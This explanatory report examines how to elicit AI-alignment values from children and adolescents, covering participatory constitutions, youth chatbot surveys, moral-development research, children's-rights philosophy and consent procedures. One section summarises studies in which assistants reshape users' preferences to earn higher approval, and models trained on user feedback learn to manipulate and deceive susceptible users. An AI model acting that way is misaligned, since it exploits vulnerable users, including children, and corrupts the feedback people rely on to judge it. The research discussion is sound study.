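# Eliciting values from children and adolescents and designing AI for developing minds

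## Why children's values are missing from AI, and who might speak for them

AI assistants, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that reply in ordinary language to what people type or say. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. The company then trains the model further so that it helps with some requests, refuses others and keeps to a certain tone. For this training, someone has to decide what counts as good behaviour. Researchers call trying to make a system act in line with people's preferences or values "alignment", and some of them have begun to ask members of the public what those values are instead of leaving the decision to developers.

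Researchers eliciting values for AI have almost always asked adults. Yet minors (everyone under 18) use the same assistants, both children up to about 12 and adolescents, or teens, from about 13 to 17. Adding younger people to the existing surveys would not be enough, because a young child may not understand the question, and what a child wants may not be good for her.

These difficulties arise together in an everyday case. If a girl writes to an assistant that she has fallen out with her best friend and feels miserable, should the assistant tell her parent?

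### From people's answers to a trained model

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) splits aligning a model to human values into three steps. The first is to elicit values from people. The second is to reconcile those values, which will conflict, into an "alignment target", a data structure that engineers can turn into a training goal. The third is to train the model towards that goal.

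Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, carried out all three. A "constitution" here is a written list of principles used to steer a model's training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) invited 1,002 Americans to help write one on Polis, an online platform where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, or vote on every statement if there were fewer than 30. Participants produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers kept 275 of the statements after moderation.

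To reconcile the votes, the team used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. It then gave each statement *s* a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of each group agrees with it, multiplied across the groups. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If 95% of one group and only 10% of the other agree, the score is about 0.1, so a large group cannot get a statement adopted if a small group rejects it. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. It then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine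 social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

The second and third steps can only use what the first step gathered. Multiplying across groups protects a minority that has voted, but the formula does not account for people whom nobody invited. The highest score was 0.96, and a statement could reach it even if every fifteen-year-old in the country would have voted against it. Perhaps fifteen-year-olds would have voted much as the adults did, but we cannot tell without their votes.

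### The age limit at the first step

Huang and colleagues chose their sample to represent the adult population of the United States by age, gender, income and geography. The PRISM dataset, a widely used record of what people want from language models, also covers only adults, but from many more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries and confirmed that all were over 18 before the survey began. Participants first described how a model should behave, then rated the replies of 21 models in 8,011 live conversations.

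Children appear in this research as people whom adults have to deal with. The PRISM survey asks participants to describe their values and gives the values they would want to teach their children as an example. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate their method with a question from a parent who wants to know how to handle misbehaving children. A child might see that situation differently, and might well ask the same assistant about it.

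Later research also reuses such datasets. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses PRISM and finds its participants sharply divided over how human-like a model should be and how strict its safeguards should be. Minors have a good deal at stake in both questions, but the study covers only disagreement among adults. Companies have also run their own consultations. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on an AI interviewer's conversations with Claude users in 159 countries. Neither title gives an age limit, and the size of a consultation does not show whether it included minors.

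The reasons minors are missing are partly guesswork. Convenience probably explains much of it. The PRISM team recruited through Prolific, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and adults can agree to take part without anyone else's permission. Habit may explain the rest. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of the research literature, found that 91% of the papers it covered named no specific group of humans whose values a system should follow. If researchers treat "human values" as a single set, any sample of humans will seem adequate, and they won't notice who is missing from it.

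The age limit is still a decision about values. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that the designers of any participatory procedure make normative judgments, above all about who takes part, before any participant has spoken. The case for public input is also hard to reconcile with a limit at 18. Huang and colleagues argue that developers anticipate harm best when they work with the communities that a system affects. Klingefjord and colleagues call an alignment target legitimate only if the people affected by the model would recognise and endorse the values behind it. By either standard, it matters how many minors these systems affect.

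### How many minors use chatbots

The most recent American figures come from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use, and appear in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). In a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, 65% had used AI in their free time, including 77% of teens. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one. Among 13-year-olds, 73% had. About a quarter of children aged 9 to 12 used AI every week.

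An earlier and often cited Pew Research Center survey found that 64% of American teens use chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which covered 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Only about half of the teens' parents said their teen used chatbots. By comparison, 49% of American adults ever use them, according to Pew's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), which is based on a February 2026 survey. The surveys worded their questions differently, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but the gap between teens and adults is 15 points.

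AI use is similar in Britain. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, puts it at 56% of those aged 8 to 17. Outside the richest countries, fewer children use AI and the gap between generations is wider. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) covers internet users aged 12 to 17 in ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 38% had used AI, compared with 12% of their parents or caregivers. The interviews ended in early 2025, so the shares are probably higher now.

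The more relevant figure for the girl who has fallen out with her friend is how many minors bring their troubles to a chatbot. Survey estimates differ by a factor of five. The highest is from the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation that surveyed 5,500 pupils, as reported in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

| Source | Who answered | Use that the survey counted | Share |
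|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US teens, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Ofcom | UK minors, 8–17 | Someone to talk to, or "as a friend" | 11% |
| UNICEF Innocenti | AI users aged 12–17 in ten countries | Advice about things that worry them | 11% |
| KJZZ, on the JED Foundation's survey | US pupils, 9–17 | Schoolwork, and also companionship or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

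Much of the difference may come from the wording. A fifteen-year-old quoted by KJZZ was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He was certainly stressed, but he might not have ticked a box marked "emotional support". The lower figures are safer to rely on, and even they mean that roughly one in nine British minors has treated a chatbot as someone to talk to.

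Heavy use of AI does not show that minors like it. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 11% of teen users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other kind of screen media in the survey. A company that looked only at its traffic would learn very little about what its younger users care about.

### Basic terms

A *value* is a goal that a person considers important across situations. A girl who values loyalty, for example, looks for it in her friends, her brother and her football team. A *preference* is liking one option more than another on a particular occasion, such as when the same girl would rather talk to her aunt than her mother one evening.

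Klingefjord and colleagues define values somewhat differently. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count a criterion for making a choice as a value if it is more than a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow for intimacy, but only the second criterion is a value. They also distrust one-word values such as "justice" or "family", which they consider too vague to shape a model's reply. The example of the quarrel partly supports this objection. Knowing that a girl values honesty, or her family, does not settle whether an assistant should write to her mother, so anyone who asks children about their values also needs a way to work out how those values apply in particular situations.

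*Value elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what people value so that a system can be built to respect it. For example, a researcher might ask a class of ten-year-olds what a good helper would do with a secret and write down their reasons. A *proxy* is a person, usually a parent, who answers in the child's place, such as a father who fills in a questionnaire about what matters to his six-year-old son. A child's *best interests* are what is good for the child overall, which may differ from what the child wants. A boy may beg to stay home to avoid a former friend, for instance, and still be better off going to school.

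The last term, *suggestibility*, is a person's tendency to change their answers or beliefs under the influence of a question, an interviewer or a group. For example, a child with no view on whether parents should hear about quarrels may form one after the interviewer says that sensible children tell their mothers everything.

### Four people who might answer

Someone has to decide what the assistant does when the girl tells it about the quarrel, and there are four candidates. The first is the girl as she is now. She may want nobody to know, or she may want her mother to know but be unable to say so.

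The second is her parent, who can say what he himself would wish and what he thinks his daughter would wish. Researchers have to be clear about which they are asking for. The third is professionals or the state. Psychologists, teachers and doctors have seen many children in similar trouble, while a legislature can set one rule for all of them. The fourth is the adult the girl will become, who may be glad that the assistant spoke up or may resent it. Nobody can interview her yet, so anyone who wants her opinion has to estimate it, perhaps by asking today's adults about their own childhoods.

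There is little direct evidence on the question. A participant in Collective Constitutional AI proposed that the AI should report illegal activity, which is related because it also concerns when an assistant should pass on what a user has told it. The moderators removed the statement before it could affect the result because the model had no way to report anything. That reason would not apply to an assistant that can send a message to a parent's phone.

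*More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026), a press release from the Family Online Safety Institute, describes a survey of 1,003 American teens who use chatbots and 1,002 parents of such teens. In the survey, 84% of the teens said they would be okay with a parent checking their chat history, and 81% of teens and 89% of parents said it would be helpful if parents received a warning when a teen asks a "concerning question". These high figures suggest that many teens don't want secrecy above all. But most people wouldn't call a quarrel with a friend a concerning question, and teens who would let a parent look at their chats may not want the assistant to report on them.

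An assistant also cannot easily tell a passing quarrel from a more serious problem. According to KJZZ, pupils in the JED Foundation's survey who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. The data cannot show whether chatbot use contributed to the distress or resulted from it.

The girl's age changes the case enough to make it three separate questions. Suppose she is seven. There is almost no survey data on children her age, since Ofcom's figures on AI start at eight and the American ones at nine. She is probably using a parent's device, her parents probably arrange most of her meetings with friends, and a call to the other family may settle the quarrel by the weekend. She may not know that an assistant could pass on what she tells it. For her, much of the question is whether she can understand what telling would involve.

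At twelve she very likely has her own phone, since Ofcom found that 83% of eleven-year-olds in Britain own a smartphone, compared with 56% of ten-year-olds. Part of the quarrel may be happening in a group chat her parents have never seen. A parent who steps in might help her or embarrass her in front of the whole class. Because the most popular chatbots do not officially allow users under 13, a message to her parent could also reveal that she was using one.

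She is sixteen, and in two years no one would think of informing her parents. The quarrel may be about a relationship or something the friend told her in confidence, so a message home could expose another young person who has not agreed to it. She can probably explain what she wants and why. It is still unclear whether anything short of danger would justify overruling her.

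## Deciding whose answer counts on which question

The girl, her parent, a psychologist and the adult she will become could each give a different answer about the quarrel, and someone has to choose between them. The choice depends partly on how much weight a child's answer deserves at seven, twelve and sixteen. It also depends on the question, because a seven-year-old who cannot tell whether a stranger online is dangerous may still know better than anyone which friend she wants back.

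### Kohlberg's stages

Most research on how moral reasoning develops starts from the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who built on Jean Piaget's work in a 1958 dissertation at the University of Chicago. Kohlberg read boys short dilemmas and asked them to justify their answers. In the best known, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. He cannot afford it because the druggist charges ten times what it costs to make. Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons, not whether they said yes or no, and sorted the reasons into six stages on three levels. The last column below applies the stages to the quarrel, with an invented reason for each stage for telling the girl's mother.

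| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A reason for telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying, and so avoiding punishment | "You get in trouble for keeping secrets." |
| Preconventional | 2 | Getting something in return | "If I tell Mum, she'll let me stay home." |
| Conventional | 3 | Being good in the eyes of people close to you | "A good daughter tells her mum." |
| Conventional | 4 | Keeping the rules that a society needs | "Parents are responsible for us, so they have to know." |
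| Postconventional | 5 | Following terms that people could fairly agree on | "We promised at home to tell each other when something's wrong." |
| Postconventional | 6 | Acting on principles that hold for everyone | "Anyone who has to care for someone deserves the truth from them." |

Kohlberg held that people move through these stages in order and skip none. He and his colleagues followed the same boys for about twenty years, and the results mostly fit that order. Ten-year-olds tended to reason at or near stage 2, stage 3 was common in the mid-teens, and few of the men reached stage 5. On this account, a researcher who asks a seven-year-old what an assistant should do with a secret will mostly learn what she thinks adults punish.

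Carol Gilligan objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg had based his scale on boys, and that his scoring favoured appeals to principle over appeals to relationships. A girl who thinks first about what telling would do to her mother and her friend is scored at stage 3, however carefully she reasons. Later reviews found little difference between the scores of males and females, which weakens the claim that girls are scored unfairly. But the point about relationships still matters here, because a quarrel between friends is mostly about their relationship. Researchers who took the dilemmas abroad also found very few people at the top stages in village societies, which may be a fault of the scale. A child who can see that something is unfair but cannot explain why will also get a low score, so the method favours good talkers.

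### Moral rules and conventions

Elliot Turiel raised a more damaging objection, that Kohlberg's dilemmas mixed several kinds of question. Heinz has to weigh a life against a law about property, and a boy who tells him to obey the law may be confused by the mixture but still see the harm. Turiel and his colleagues therefore asked about each kind separately, an approach psychologists now call social domain theory. *Moral* questions concern harm, fairness and rights. *Conventional* questions concern rules that help a group run smoothly but could easily have been different, such as what pupils call their teacher. *Prudential* questions concern a person's own safety and health. Larry Nucci added the *personal* domain, which covers matters that people regard as their own business.

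To find out which kind of question a child thinks she is facing, researchers describe a misdeed and ask whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it, if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at a different school. Judith Smetana did this in 1981 with nursery-school children, the youngest about two and a half, using pictures of ten misdeeds. Some were moral, such as hitting another child or taking her apple, and others broke a nursery convention, such as not saying grace before a snack. The children rated the moral misdeeds as more serious and more deserving of punishment, and were more likely to say that these would be wrong even without a rule. Nucci and Turiel had earlier watched preschoolers at play and questioned them about incidents the children had just seen. The children's answers agreed with the researchers' classification of the incidents as moral or conventional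 more than four times out of five.

Children draw this distinction even about God's rules. Nucci asked children from Amish-Mennonite and observant Jewish families to suppose that scripture contained no rule against working on the day of rest, and they generally said that working would be fine. When he asked them to suppose that God had commanded stealing, most said that stealing would still be wrong. If they had equated right with obedience, they would have said that God's command made stealing right.

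Many studies have replicated the basic result, which is solid for simple cases, but critics question how widely it applies. Richard Shweder and colleagues interviewed families in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and found that both children and adults condemned as grave wrongs some acts that Americans would consider matters of convention, such as a son eating chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these families believed the act would harm the dead man's soul, so they shared Americans' concept of harm but differed about the facts. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a company with users in a hundred countries still cannot rely on Californian judgments about which rules are only conventions.

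A four-year-old who knows that hitting is wrong even without a rule against it can recognise a clear moral case, but the preschool studies don't show that she can weigh a friend's secret against a friend's safety. Still, she does more than repeat adult commands when she answers a moral question, which is a reason to ask her.

### The personal domain and its disputed border

Nucci found that people from early primary school to university think nobody else should regulate certain choices, such as who their friends are or what they write in a diary. Parents accept this in principle. Mothers of young children told Nucci and Smetana that a child should decide some things for herself, typically clothes, food and playmates, but should not have the final say on her own safety or on hurting others.

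The division between what parents decide and what children decide for themselves shifts as children grow, and families argue over it. In the late 1980s Smetana questioned 102 American families, with children aged roughly 10 to 18, about their actual conflicts. Most were about everyday matters such as chores, bedrooms and homework. Parents usually appealed to convention (people who share a house tidy up), while adolescents usually said the matter was theirs to decide (it's my room). In related studies, parents and adolescents largely agreed that parents may set moral rules. They disagreed over personal matters, friendships and issues that straddle two domains, where adolescents claimed more authority for themselves than their parents would grant. Jenny Yau and Smetana later found similar disputes among Chinese adolescents in Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

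In 2006 Smetana and colleagues asked 276 American adolescents in the ninth and twelfth grades, and their parents, what adolescents are obliged to tell their parents. The obligation was judged strongest for prudential matters and weakest for personal ones, and parents saw a stronger obligation than their children did. So a fifteen-year-old who doesn't tell her parents about a quarrel probably thinks she is doing nothing wrong. If the quarrel has led her to stop eating, she and her parents would be more likely to agree that she should tell them.

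Given these findings, a disagreement in a survey may be about how to classify a case rather than about principles. Suppose that 70% of parents want an assistant to report quarrels and 70% of teens do not. Both groups may agree that parents should hear about danger and that teens may keep private things private, but differ on which of these a quarrel is. A compromise such as a weekly summary might not address that difference. Researchers therefore need to ask how people classify the case as well as what they want done about it.

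### The case for the child's own answer

Psychology can show what a child understands, but not whose answer should win. The nearest thing to an international agreement on that question is the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, most countries have ratified it, though not the United States, where several of the largest AI companies are based. Article 12 gives any child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and requires states to give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". Article 5 requires states to respect parents' role in guiding the child in a way that fits her "evolving capacities". The UN committee that monitors the treaty discourages countries from setting a minimum age for the right in Article 12.

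There are good reasons to take the child's answer seriously. She knows how bad the quarrel feels and whether her mother will help or make a scene, and she will have to walk into class the next morning. Hearing her matters even if she turns out to be wrong, because people have a complaint when others decide about them without asking. But the treaty doesn't specify how much weight is "due weight", so someone who gives a seven-year-old's opinion almost none has arguably complied. It also binds only states, which leaves companies to work out their own obligations.

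Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* distinguishes opinions with *consultative* force, which others must consider but may overrule, from opinions with *authoritative* force, which settle the matter. A father who lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas is consulting her, because he is ready to step in if she picks the thin ones on a cold night. If he tried to force his wife into warmer pyjamas, she could object that he was treating her like a child. Article 12 guarantees that children are consulted, but whether their answers should ever have authoritative force is a separate question.

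The philosopher Howard Cohen, writing in 1980, thought that it should. On Schapiro's account, he accepted that children reason less well than adults, but held that this entitles them to help without giving anyone the right to impose it. Adults who lack expertise hire lawyers and accountants and remain free to ignore their advice, and Cohen wanted children to have advisers on similar terms from a very young age. An AI assistant is an obvious candidate for this role. An assistant that followed Cohen's view would tell the girl that her mother might help, offer to draft a message, and leave the rest to her.

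Schapiro takes Cohen's challenge as the test that any defence of adult authority must pass. Most defences fail, she argues, because they rest on *proficiency*, the idea that adults may choose for children because children choose badly. Many adults also choose badly, and that doesn't entitle anyone to run their lives. Schapiro instead appeals to *attributability*, or whether a choice is truly the person's own. Drawing on Kant, she describes a full person as someone who can step back from her impulses, ask whether they give her good reasons and act on her own authority. A child is still developing this ability, so although she causes her choices, they are not yet fully her own. Schapiro compares her to a severely depressed friend who sets out to quit a job she normally finds satisfying. Stopping the friend may be permissible if the illness has taken over her judgment, so that the decision is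 not truly hers. The difference is that the friend has lost an ability that the child has not yet fully developed.

That alone does not entitle adults to take over. They also have to govern the child better than her instincts would, by protecting her interests and helping her become able to govern herself. As far as possible, they should give reasons in the form of a principle she could one day adopt, even if she can't follow it yet, which rules out "because the app told me."

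The argument fits a toddler much better than a sixteen-year-old. Schapiro acknowledges finer divisions among the young but sets them aside to explain the basic one between children and adults. Her earlier article, *What is a child?* (1999), suggested that children gain authority one area of life at a time. She later revised this view, holding that attributability settles only whether adults have authority over children at all, and that proficiency then decides which freedoms to grant. Her earlier view would suit a scheme that divides authority by type of question. Under the later one, adults may still adopt such a scheme, but the authority they delegate remains theirs. The philosopher Gheaus places Schapiro in a long tradition that treats childhood as a deficiency, and contrasts it with the view that childhood has special goods of its own. If childhood does have such goods, an assistant that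 only prepares the girl for adulthood fails to protect some of what it should.

### The case for the parent

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend parental authority by asking why children should have parents at all, rather than state nurseries or robots. Their answer, which Swift sets out in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, is that children need a close and lasting relationship with particular adults who love them and exercise authority over them. A child learns self-control and empathy by identifying with someone she loves. The relationship works only if parents can be spontaneous, so they need some freedom from supervision. Someone who picked bedtime stories by following an official manual to the letter would not give the child what she needs from a parent.

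Brighouse and Swift (2015), in *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity*, argue that parents have exactly the rights that the parent-child relationship requires, the minimum compatible with its benefits. They see the parent as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act for another person, and part of that duty is to help the child become an adult who no longer needs one. They distinguish day-to-day authority, such as discipline, from authority over large decisions, such as schooling or religion, and think parents could have much less authority over the large decisions than they do now without losing what matters in the relationship. Swift also draws a distinction that resembles the psychologists' domains. He thinks parents should deliberately teach honesty and respect for others, because those concern how people treat each other, but should be much more careful about steering a child on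 matters of private conscience.

The account gives an assistant good reason to leave parents room to decide, but it may also count against reporting the quarrel. If the relationship is what matters, a daughter strengthens it by telling her father that she is miserable, whereas a notification gives him the same fact without her having confided in him. He might handle the news very well, but she might also conclude that anything she types will reach him and stop writing to the assistant.

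Parents who want broader rights will think this view gives them too few. Stroud, a critic whom Brighouse and Swift quote, suggests that a person's strong desire to do something with her life, including raising children, is enough to create a presumption in favour of letting her do it. Brighouse and Swift answer that wanting to control another human being does not justify doing so. In *Why the Family?*, Ferracioli (2015) objects that they neglect the different stages of the parent-child relationship. This matters for a sixteen-year-old because much of the case for combining love with discipline is based on early childhood. In *Family Values Reconsidered*, Brighouse and Swift concede that they had not been entirely clear about how far parents may shape their children's values.

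### The case for best interests

A girl in danger may beg the assistant to tell no one, and the danger may be her father. Only a standard that takes priority over both their wishes can deal with that case, and Article 3 of the Convention provides one by making the child's best interests "a primary consideration". *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) applies the same standard to parenthood, arguing that adults have rights over a child only if this is in her best interest, and so have significantly fewer rights than people generally think.

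Someone still has to apply the best-interests standard. A psychologist may know how most quarrels between twelve-year-olds end, but not whether a particular girl's mother is kind. The standard also sets no limit on how often an assistant should interfere. If telling parents helped in 55% of cases, an assistant that pursued best interests one case at a time would report most of a girl's private troubles. Schapiro notes that a defender of this approach must weigh the child's frustration against the benefits of interfering, and must also explain why the same weighing would not justify interfering with imprudent adults. A better version applies the standard to the assistant's general rule about what to report, because girls who learn that it reports quarrels may stop telling it about anything, including the things a parent urgently needs to know.

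### The case for the future adult

Joel Feinberg's 1980 paper "The Child's Right to an Open Future" brought the interests of the future adult into the debate about who decides for a child. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* describes appeals to this right as commonplace in applied ethics, especially in debates about choosing children's genes.

According to the discussion of Feinberg and Mills, nobody agrees on exactly what threatens a child's open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg distinguished a child's rights to food, shelter and care from "rights-in-trust", which adults hold for her until she can use them. For example, someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates her right to walk years before she could have exercised it. A trustee protects these rights against parents and partly against the child herself.

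The idea explains why a choice she can never undo deserves more caution than one she can reverse next week. It helps less with ordinary life, because every upbringing closes some options. Hours spent training as a violinist can't be spent training as a footballer, and there is no agreed way to measure which child has the more open future. Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, also asks who sets up such a trust, how the trustee is chosen and who exactly the beneficiary is. The quarrel itself will probably close very few options, though a permanent record of what she typed about it might close more.

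### When the assistant shapes its own judge

The girl's approval at twenty-five may not settle which assistant to build, because by then she may have talked to it for years, and it may have helped form the values she uses to judge it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for users in general. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice could then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

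In their model, the world at step *t* is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant takes an action $a_t$, which can change both. $R_\theta$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ would give to what happened. An assistant that answers only to the final self chooses its policy $\pi$, its way of acting, to achieve

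$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\theta_H$ is the state in which she ends up. The assistant's actions affect $\theta_H$, so it has two ways to raise the total. It can serve her well, or it can turn her into someone who gives high scores. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence.

Scoring each moment by the person's state at that moment does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at minus 100, but it makes him a believer who scores every later one at plus 100. From the third step on, the total is positive, so the scoring favors converting him. Scoring every moment by his initial values prevents that conversion but risks locking a person into those values. For a child this would be absurd,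 because nobody wants an assistant that serves the values of a seven-year-old until she is thirty.

They compare eight such standards and find a flaw in each. One uses the values the person would have developed without the AI. For children, these can be roughly estimated for now by asking today's adults, who grew up without chatbots, what they are glad their parents did or didn't know. But most of these adults also grew up without group chats, and in a few decades there will be no adults left who grew up without chatbots. Another treats one set of values as correct, which in practice leaves the decision to whoever chooses that set.

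The most cautious standard allows a policy only if every self that the person could become would find it at least as good as an assistant that did nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \geq\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score as judged from state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Automatic reports to parents would probably fail, since at least one possible sixteen-year-old would rather have no assistant than one that reports on her. Gently suggesting that she talk to her mother has a better chance, but it also fails if she could become someone who resents any mention of her mother. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings only doing nothing will pass. They also point out that influence is the purpose of educational assistants, and a tutor that left a child's mind unchanged would be useless.

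In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, and even when these made up only 2% of the total, the models learned to target them while treating the rest normally. The study did not involve real children, but if children are easier to sway than adults, a company that checks its assistant mainly on adults could miss the problem. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) recommends that systems keep adapting as people's values change. That would avoid locking in a child's current values, but a system that follows every change would still need some way to tell whether the change came from growing up or from the system's own influence.

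Parents also shape the people who will later judge them. Swift admits that the loving relationship a child needs to become autonomous also threatens her autonomy. But she needs that relationship, and a parent has a duty to act for her, whereas companies, as Carroll and colleagues note, build AI under economic incentives that are often at odds with users' well-being. So if grown-up users approve of an assistant, that is weak evidence that it treated them well as children, particularly if they used it heavily.

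### An allocation by question and age

Each of the four candidates has a stronger claim on some questions than on others, so none should win every time. The scheme below is one defensible way to divide the questions. By default, people decide what mainly concerns themselves, unless someone else stands to suffer, a household needs a common rule, or the child faces a serious harm that she cannot yet judge. Swift quotes Shelley Burtt's principle that authority over others should extend only as far as "making up the deficits" that justify it. It follows that adult authority should shrink as the child grows.

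| Type of question | At seven | At twelve | At sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, such as whom to confide in | The child chooses within limits set by a parent | The child decides, and a parent may advise | The adolescent decides |
| Prudential, such as meeting a stranger | A parent decides with professional guidance | A parent decides after hearing the child | The adolescent decides on minor risks; professionals set the threshold for serious ones |
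| Conventional, such as phones at dinner | The parent or school decides | The parent or school decides after hearing the child | The family negotiates, with the parent's word final on shared matters |
| Moral, such as spreading a rumour | Shared standards apply, and adults explain them | Shared standards apply, and the child may contest them | Shared standards apply, and the adolescent helps to set them |

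The table has no column for the adult the child will become. Her interests matter most when a choice is hard to reverse, and adults should then prefer an option that lets her change course later. The ages are only rough guides, because the capacity to make decisions varies between children and between kinds of decision.

People will often disagree about which row a question belongs in. The scheme treats a matter as personal unless someone can name the specific harm or shared interest that makes it something else. This default favours adolescents in the disputes Smetana recorded. It is justified because real dangers still fall in the prudential row, whereas if parents could reclassify anything as a safety matter, nothing would be left in the personal row.

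A company drawing up general rules can use the same division to decide whom to ask. On personal questions, it should ask minors of the age concerned and let their answers set the default. On prudential questions, professionals should set the threshold for stepping in, and minors can advise on how to do it without humiliating anyone. Families can settle most conventions, such as bedtimes, for themselves, since a survey can't determine the right answer. On moral questions, the company should consult the widest possible public, including minors, though majority support could not make cruelty acceptable.

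### Applying it to the quarrel

Whether to confide in a parent about a friend is a personal question, as long as nothing more serious is happening. But because the girl is seven and depends on her parent to do anything about such upsets, he may choose to hear about them. The assistant should tell her about this arrangement beforehand, in words she understands, and ask how she would like him to find out. If he has not chosen this, the assistant should only encourage her to talk to him.

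If the girl is twelve, the assistant should not tell her mother about the quarrel. It can ask whether her mother knows, and help her find the words. If the quarrel has turned into sustained bullying, or she has begun to hurt herself, the question becomes prudential and a parent should normally be told, unless the parent is part of the danger. This holds even if a house rule says the assistant must report everything, because such a rule does not make a friendship a matter of convention. If she is sixteen, the assistant should again not tell unless there is serious danger, and there is also a moral reason not to if a report would expose what her friend told her in confidence.

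Cohen would reject the arrangement for the seven-year-old because it imposes help that he thought adults may only offer. Someone who starts from Articles 5 and 12 could accept most of the scheme but would object to fixed ages, and might ask why a mature nine-year-old has to wait. A father with a broad view of parental rights would reject the answer at twelve outright, on the grounds that a company in another country has no right to decide what he may know about his own daughter. Brighouse and Swift would object to less, though they might worry that an outside rule would limit the day-to-day discretion that parents need.

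A strict defender of best interests would reject silence whenever telling would help, as when a lonely twelve-year-old has a patient mother who would have known what to do. Feinberg's followers could say that the future adult's interests are considered too late, since many small, reversible choices can together narrow a person's options as much as one large choice. Schapiro, on her later view, would deny that the twelve-year-old "decides" anything, because adults have chosen to let her answer stand and remain responsible for that choice.

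The analysis by Carroll and colleagues raises a problem even for the mildest part of the scheme. An assistant that suggests a girl talk to her mother every time she is upset also shapes her views about mothers and secrets. If she thanks it at twenty-five, she may do so because the advice was good or because she heard it so often.

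## Getting consent from parents and agreement from children

Using minors' own answers to set the default on personal questions requires interviewing minors, and researchers need two permissions to do that. *Consent* is legally valid permission, which for a minor usually comes from a parent. *Assent* is the child's own agreement, which may have no legal force. A girl may be willing to talk without knowing who will see her answers, and her father can spot risks in a privacy notice that she would miss. But his signature doesn't show that she wants to talk to a stranger about her friends.

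Research rules in many countries call for both a parent's consent and the child's agreement, known as assent, but give little guidance on how to obtain assent. *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children* notes that Canadian guidance lets a child under 16 refuse even if her parent has consented, but that neither Canada nor the United States specifies an age or a method for obtaining assent. A company that surveys its own users may fall outside research rules, but privacy law can still apply. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires commercial online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13.

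### The procedure in order

The researcher goes to the parent first, so that no child has to decide whether to tell her family that a stranger has approached her. The consent form should explain what the questions are about, who will keep the answers and how they will be used.

Next, the researcher explains the study to the child. *Why children's research assent matters* (Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen et al., 2026) is about children with cancer, mainly aged 7 to 14, but much of its advice applies here too. It recommends giving information in steps, repeating the main points, stressing that taking part is voluntary and not overstating the benefits. A researcher might tell a seven-year-old, "We're asking lots of children what a computer helper should do when someone is sad. We'll use the answers to teach it. You don't have to join in." A sixteen-year-old should also hear which company is paying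 and whether it will sell the result.

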